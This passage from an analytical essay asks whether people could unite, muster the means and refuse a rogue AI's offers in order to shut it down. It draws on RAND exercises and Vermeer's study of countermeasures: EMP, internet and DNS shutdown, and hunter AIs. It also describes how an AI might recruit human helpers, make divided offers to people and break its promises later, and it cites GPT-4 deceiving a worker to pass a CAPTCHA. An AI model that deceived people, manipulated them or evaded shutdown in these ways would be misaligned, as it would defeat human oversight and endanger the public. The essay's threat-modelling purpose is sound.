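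*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, published the same year, points the other way. Marija Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz found that people who saw automation as a greater threat to jobs also had more negative views of immigrants. Both findings could be right, since robots may make other humans seem alike while a shortage of jobs may make them rivals. Neither paper tested how people respond to a machine that attacks them. The experiments also measured attitudes soon after people had read or thought about robots, whereas a war might last for years.

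An older experiment suggests that working together matters more than feeling alike. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif divided 22 boys at an Oklahoma summer camp into two groups and set them against each other in contests. Bringing the groups together for meals only gave them more chances to fight. They became friendlier after they had to solve shared problems, such as a broken water supply. But the boys could all see that they had no water, and they could all help repair the supply.

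The coronavirus pandemic was a more realistic test, because the virus threatened people in every country and party. In the summer of 2020 the Pew Research Center asked people in 14 countries whether the outbreak had left their country more united or more divided. About three-quarters of Americans said more divided, while nearly as large a share of Danes said more united. The same threat can unite one country and divide another, perhaps because people trust one another much more in some countries than in others.

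American opinion on AI already divides partly along party lines. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. These gaps are smaller than those on many other issues, and most people in both parties want AI to stay under human control. But if supporting a shutdown became a sign of loyalty to one party, the other might oppose it for that reason alone.

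Rivalry between states is probably a larger obstacle. Trump opposes slowing down because he fears that China will gain an advantage, and Amodei says authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Chinese critics called the American companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic". CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites one expert who thinks that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. One reason to agree is that inspectors could count missile silos, but counting chips would not show which ones were training a dangerous model, because the same chips also do ordinary work.

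Governments that see one another as the main danger could repeat Moctezuma's mistake and overlook misaligned AI. Players in all four of RAND's exercises said a private channel to China about rogue AI would help. In September 2026, after Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with Beijing. A channel makes it easier to ask for help in a crisis, but it does not oblige either government to slow down or to believe what the other tells it.

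Some people would take the AI's side. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, came to believe that the company's chatbot was conscious and said he had found it a lawyer. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who later shared the Turing Award, argued in 2023 that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and should not fear it. None of these people was helping an AI attack anyone, and people who love a chatbot might turn against it if it attacked people. But they might well oppose shutting it down while the evidence against it was unclear.

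Others might help without knowing it. In tests before its release in 2023, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a freelance worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. An AI that could copy itself would need people to rent buildings, sign contracts and repair machines, but far fewer than the tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans who fought for Cortés. Many people would do that work for ordinary wages.

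Unity therefore looks like the condition people are least likely to meet. They might not need complete unity, since a few governments control most of the largest data centres and chip factories. The United States and China could together do a great deal without the rest of the world, but RAND's players found it hard to see how they could cooperate while either suspected the other of the attack.

### Having the means

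People own the chips, the power stations and the buildings, so at present they have more resources of their own than the Afghan Republic did, but using them without harming themselves is harder. Players in all four RAND exercises doubted that the United States could shut down large numbers of connected machines, or even tell which ones it most needed to shut down. Private companies own most of these machines, and many robots come from abroad. Some players suggested building physical off-switches into them. Smith and colleagues report that many players thought a rogue AI that had spread as far as the one in the scenario might be nearly impossible to counter.

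*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures that the United States might be able to take alone, quickly and worldwide.

| Measure | What it might do | Why it might fail | Damage to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear explosions at high altitude** | Damage electronics and power grids below | Buildings shield computers, and a nation has a limited number of warheads | Loss of electricity and communications, and possibly nuclear war |
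| **Shutting down the internet** | Stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating | The AI may find other routes, and existing copies would survive | Disruption of banking, public safety and industry |
| **Specialised AI programs** | Take computers away from the rogue AI, or find and delete it | The rogue AI may adapt faster | Lost computing power, and a possible second loss of control |

A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre conductor and destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other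 nuclear powers would see what looked like a surprise attack and might respond in kind. Even if they did not, the pulse might harm people more than the AI, since they would lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight it.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but hard to do. One target would be the domain name system, which converts website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. If all the root servers shut down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired, but an AI could keep its own list of addresses. Cutting physical connections would be more thorough, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, as well as many private links. A shutdown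 would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it without the internet.

The third measure would use specialised AI programs, either to occupy computers that the rogue AI needs or to hunt and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two, though it is speculative. The hunting programs could have whole data centres to themselves, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power. But a program given enough freedom to beat the rogue AI might itself escape control.

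Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably and that prevention matters most. This is convincing for an AI that has already spread around the world, but he left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, because he wanted options with global reach. Local measures would be much cheaper, so the cost of stopping an AI depends heavily on how early people act.

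Whether people would accept the losses from a shutdown also depends on how much they rely on AI by then. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte of companies that already use AI, cited in Jackson's RAND paper on AI accidents, nearly a quarter used AI agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them. A shutdown might set a company back a few days if it still employs people who can do the work, but a company that has replaced them might go out of business, much as the Afghan air force stopped working without its contractors.

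Defenders may also need AI to fight AI. In every RAND exercise, at least some players argued that the country would need AI-based cyberdefence, and they wanted plans to keep developing it during an attack. That could make a government reluctant to shut down the companies that supply its defences. The government would also depend on systems that might share the enemy's faults.

People have the means to stop an AI that they find early, but those means become less effective and more expensive to use as the AI spreads and the economy comes to depend on it. Slowing development would help mainly if people used the extra time to build off-switches, backup systems and ways of tracing attacks.

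### Having nowhere to go

If an AI intended to kill everyone, nobody would have an acceptable way out, and people who understood this would have every reason to fight. But others might give up because they thought they had one, as soldiers did in Afghanistan and Syria.

An AI would probably have more to offer than the Taliban did. It might provide income, medical treatment or protection from other AI systems, and half of Americans already say AI is good for them personally. It could also make different offers to different people, so that a government, a company and a worker each thought they had secured good terms. Only some people would need to accept, because a shutdown would require many people to act together, and a few who refused to take part could delay it.

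Some offers from the AI might be worth taking while it still needed people, as the settlement in South Africa was for many whites. Later the AI might have no reason to keep its promises, and people who had relied on them could end up in the position of Syria's Alawites.
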